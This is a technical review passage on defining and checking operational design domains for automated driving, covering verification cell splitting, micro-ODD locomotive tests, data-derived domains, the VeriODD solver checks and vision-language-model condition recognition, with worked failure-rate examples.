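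| Tests | Sideways speed | Yaw rate | Sideways position | Relative yaw angle | Previous steering | Disturbance | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 50,960 |
| 40,000 | 39 | 21 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 6.9 million |
| 80,000 | 41 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 3 | 11.7 million |

Cheng and Yan observe that few cuts are needed after 40,000 tests, because most new tests agree with the old ones. But the number of cells still grew by 69% between then and the end, when the 80,000 tests could occupy at most 0.7% of the cells. In all the other cells, the believed equivalence is untested.

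The 109 cuts produced 11.7 million cells because each cut runs through the whole domain. Tiler's adaptive version instead split only the tile that needed it.

The cuts are also a poor guide to which inputs matter, because the program always tried the inputs in a fixed order, starting with sideways speed. When Cheng and Yan reversed the order, sideways speed had 1 interval instead of 28 after 1,000 tests, and the previous steering angle had 16 instead of 2.

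Many of the cuts were unavoidable, as with the advisories in the ACAS Xu map, because even a correct network has to change its output somewhere. An evaluation function that checked whether the steering was close enough to the correct value would probably need far fewer cells, and the result would be more informative about safety.

### Cubes on a railway track

A team can also work from the bottom up by writing one very narrow micro-ODD, testing it thoroughly and then adding others. Schäfer and Cichon (2025) did this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*. They simulated a shunting locomotive that finds obstacles by grouping LiDAR points, without a neural network. The results therefore provide little evidence about perception networks in cars, though Schäfer and Cichon suggest the method for roads too.

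They describe the micro-ODD under four headings:

- **Scenery:** the route from track 155 to track 112 of the Munich North shunting yard, with lamp posts and a few trees.
- **Environment:** a clear sky and little wind between 10 am and 2 pm.
- **Operation:** drive to track 112 and stop there, without coupling to other vehicles.
- **Dynamic elements:** a cube with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres.

ODD descriptions often name particular obstacles, such as rabbits, but no such list can be complete. Schäfer and Cichon also consider obstacle classification by machine learning not yet ready for licensing. Their locomotive only has to detect whether something blocks its path, so a plain cube can stand in for any obstacle. The cubes range in size from the smallest object the locomotive must detect to roughly a freight wagon.

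Four scenarios covered the route, with a new one starting wherever the track layout added something, such as a switch. They had eight variants in total, for instance with a cube on the locomotive's own track or on the neighbouring one. Each variant was run without a cube and with each of six cube sizes, which made 56 runs. The main outcome was whether the locomotive crashed or stopped safely.

When a cube stood on the locomotive's own track after the first switch, the locomotive stopped safely for cubes with edges of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. At 2 metres, detection began to flicker and the locomotive failed the test. It did not detect larger cubes at all, because the default settings of the grouping algorithm did not suit them. A test with a few small objects would have missed this failure, although the most obvious obstacle in a shunting yard is a large one, a wagon on the track. Schäfer and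 Cichon do not report the total number of crashes and safe stops.

The other faults were unrelated to the size of the cube. The locomotive stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track because its digital map had only 27 points for a route of 1.5 kilometres. If the points are evenly spaced, they are about 58 metres apart, and on a curve with a radius of 200 metres, a straight line between two of them is up to 2.1 metres from the track. Stopping for these cubes was harmless but wrong, and it would have counted as a success if the only criterion had been "crash or safe stop". The locomotive also failed to stop at its destination on an empty track because it was not programmed to.

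Because so little varied between runs, the researchers could trace each failure to a cause. But the result covers only a few hours of sunny weather on one route, with a single run for each size and variant. Dusk, rain and snow would each need new micro-ODDs.

Cubes would also be a weaker test for a camera network than for a LiDAR algorithm that groups points, which responds mainly to shape and size. A camera network trained on cars and pedestrians may miss a grey cube but detect a van of the same size, or the reverse, so a result for the cube may not apply to real obstacles.

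### Domains worded for people

In their SafeComp 2024 position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that the description of the domain is itself the problem, because people use words such as "fog" and "urban road" whereas a network processes arrays of numbers. Two scenes that people consider alike may produce very different values inside the network, and a scene from outside the domain may produce values similar to those from scenes inside it. In a photograph they show, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus.

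Ryan and McDermid accept that a more detailed domain and more training data would close some gaps, but the mismatch would remain and the extra work could create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find out where it works, then look for ways to make the whole system safe despite the gaps. Because retraining can move the gaps, they would retrain only if a gap is dangerous and nothing else deals with it better. They admit they don't know how feasible this approach is.

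The TaxiNet results partly support them. The network did badly on clear afternoons because of the aircraft's own shadow, although most people would expect those conditions to be easy for a camera. However, Fremont and colleagues found this failure using conditions described in everyday terms, such as time of day and type of cloud. These were enough to locate the problem once the researchers tested every time of day instead of only those they expected to be hard.

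Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, separate the gaps by cause, using the example of a European traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The way the detector was trained may also have kept it from learning a sign that the data did cover. These last two gaps lie inside the ODD, so a check of the written ODD would not reveal them. More data could help with the rare sign, while the failure to learn a covered sign calls for a change to the model or its training.

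### Domains built from recordings

Another way to avoid relying on a written description is to derive the domain from recorded conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed at the German Aerospace Center. It is most useful where conditions depend on one another. For example, a written ODD might allow speeds up to 130 km/h and temperatures down to −10 °C, which includes driving at 130 km/h on ice. If drivers slow down in icy weather, the recordings don't contain that combination.

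Each recorded condition serves as an anchor with a smooth bump around it. For a condition x and anchor xᵢ, the local affinity is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ)/wᵢₖ)²),

where k runs over the measured quantities and wᵢₖ is the width of the bump. The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the N local values into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

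A condition one width away from a single anchor has an affinity of 0.61. With five anchors at that distance, the affinity rises to 0.99. If the condition is three widths away from all five, the affinity is 0.05.

The width of each bump depends on how dense the recordings are around its anchor. In dense regions, a bump extends a few times the typical gap between neighbouring anchors, so the bumps join up. Isolated anchors get narrower bumps, so a single odd recording adds little to the domain.

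A condition belongs to the domain if its affinity is at least a threshold ζ. To set ζ, Christensen and colleagues hold back some of the recordings and choose the share of ordinary conditions that the domain may wrongly exclude. With 1,000 held-back recordings and a limit of 10%, ζ is about the 100th lowest affinity among them. Engineers can also supply conditions they know are outside the domain. If one of these has too high an affinity, the method repeatedly shrinks whichever bump contributes most to it until the affinity is low enough.

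The test data came from two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true domains were known. With a 10% limit, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it recognised only 59% of the conditions in the vertical system's domain and 46% of those in the horizontal system's domain. These results are consistent with the 10% limit because it applies to conditions that occur as often as in the recordings, and the aircraft had rarely or never visited large parts of the permitted domain.

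Another test removed a region from the vertical system's domain. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the recordings, wrongly included 54.7% of the test points in that region. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when it was given examples from the region labelled as outside the domain.

However, the recordings show only which conditions a vehicle has driven in, not whether it was safe in them. If the lane camera's recordings include many drives in low sun, the method places low sun well inside the domain even if the network failed on most of those drives. Christensen and colleagues state this limit. The method also does not answer Ryan and McDermid, because it uses the recorded conditions and does not examine the network.

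Engineers could account for the network's performance by using conditions where it passed its tests as anchors and conditions where it failed as outside examples. This would produce a reliability map with smooth borders instead of a grid. The map would be unproven between the tested conditions, and the threshold would still limit only false exclusions, which are less dangerous than false inclusions.

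### Checking current conditions against a written domain

During a drive, the car has to compare current conditions with its operational design domain (ODD). *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a written ODD into logical formulas. The engineer writes the ODD in YAML, a simple text format, and the current conditions in a second file. The tool translates both and passes the formulas to Z3, a solver that checks whether they can all be true together.

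In the parking example, the system may operate if the parking space is longer than 12 metres and lies on a curve. It may not operate if the surface has puddles or snow and the space is either on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The current space is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. It meets both the permitted and the forbidden conditions, so the formulas contradict each other and Z3 reports that the situation is outside the ODD.

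The rule forbids only the combination, so the same space would be permitted if it were snow-covered but not on the shoulder or in the lane. The engineers may want this, or they may have written "and" where they meant "or". The solver can also check an ODD on its own and find rules that no situation could satisfy, but it cannot detect a consistent rule that is wrong.

If the car cannot determine the road surface, the current conditions leave it out. Z3 may then assign any surface that makes the formulas true, such as dry asphalt, and find them consistent. This result means only that the situation could be inside the ODD. To be safe, an engineer should instead check whether any possible surface would put the situation outside the ODD. The car can ignore the surface only if none would.

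Rafie and colleagues compared the translations with expected results in 145 tests. They also checked up to 5,000 sets of conditions against one small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets. Checking conditions is therefore easier than detecting them. VeriODD receives "snow-covered" as an input, and another component has to detect the snow.

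### Recognising conditions in images

A car can identify some conditions without a camera. It can calculate the sun's height from the time and its position, and get the road type from a map. Snow, worn markings and a dirty road are harder to identify, and an ODD may contain hundreds of such items. Training a separate recogniser for each would take enormous effort.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models could do the job without special training. These models take an image and written instructions and answer in text. The researchers collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions and road features, and measured recall, the share of photographs for which a model named the right one:

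| Group | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Conditions that can trigger failures | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The instructions mattered more than the choice among the three best models. GPT-4o reached 0.40 with a plain list of all 232 items, and 0.73 when the researchers divided the list among five "experts", one for each group, and told each to reason step by step. This took about 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) of instructions per photograph, which is a lot to process in a moving car. Asking the model first for the type of road and then only for items that fit it lowered recall to 0.22, because an error in the first answer caused errors in the second.

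Ünal and colleagues consider 0.73 too low for a car to rely on, but good enough for tasks such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct mistakes. Real driving would probably be harder, because they chose photographs that show each item clearly and were mostly taken in daylight. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The researchers could not use these photographs to measure how often a model reports something that is absent, because each photograph has only one label. They measured this on another dataset with fewer and more common items. GPT-4o found 92% of the items, and 82% of its reports were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its reports were correct. A false report can make a car stop or hand over control needlessly, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

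Using several consecutive images reduces missed snow less than it would if the misses were independent, because whatever hides the snow in one image is likely to hide it in the next. If the misses were independent, a model that misses snow in 27% of images would miss it in every image of a ten-image sequence only about twice in a million sequences.

Tiler's input check and the neuron-range monitors test whether an image looks familiar but do not identify the condition it shows, so they do not fill this gap.

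### What a wrong recognition does to the guarantee

A proof or failure limit for a cell holds only while the car is in that cell. In the following-distance example, suppose the rear car's software selects the micro-ODD for good brakes on a dry road and keeps a distance of 40.5 metres. The front car brakes at 1 g on a cleared strip, but the rear car is on ice, where it can brake at only 0.05 g and needs a distance of 695.3 metres. By the RSS calculation, the rear car hits the stopped car at about 25 metres per second, roughly its initial speed, even though the proof for the dry road is still correct.

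For a perception network, the loss can be expressed as a failure rate. Suppose the network fails on 0.1% of images on dry roads and 20% in snow, and snow makes up 2% of driving. The recogniser misses 27% of the snow but never mistakes a dry road for a snowy one. Of all the images it assigns to the dry cell, 0.55% then show snow:

0.02 × 0.27 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.27) = 0.0055.

The failure rate in the supposedly dry cell is 0.9945 × 0.001 + 0.0055 × 0.2, or about 0.0021, which is about twice the rate the engineers established, although the network hasn't changed. If the network had not been tested in snow, the engineers would have to assume that it always fails there, and the rate could be as high as 0.0065. More tests or a better proof for dry roads would hardly lower this figure, because most of it comes from the recogniser's errors.

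The reverse mistake, treating a dry road as icy, mainly makes the trip slower and less convenient, so it makes sense to select the cautious cell even when ice is fairly unlikely. Koopman and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge, so that a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather switches to a micro-ODD for ice before any sensor detects ice. They leave the mathematics of these switches to future work.

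A correct choice of cell can become wrong within seconds. A car may select the dry cell on dry asphalt and reach a patch of ice halfway through an emergency stop, too late to increase its distance. The limits of a micro-ODD therefore have to include every change that could plausibly happen before the car finishes braking. On a winter road with scattered ice, the car has to keep the long distance on dry stretches too.
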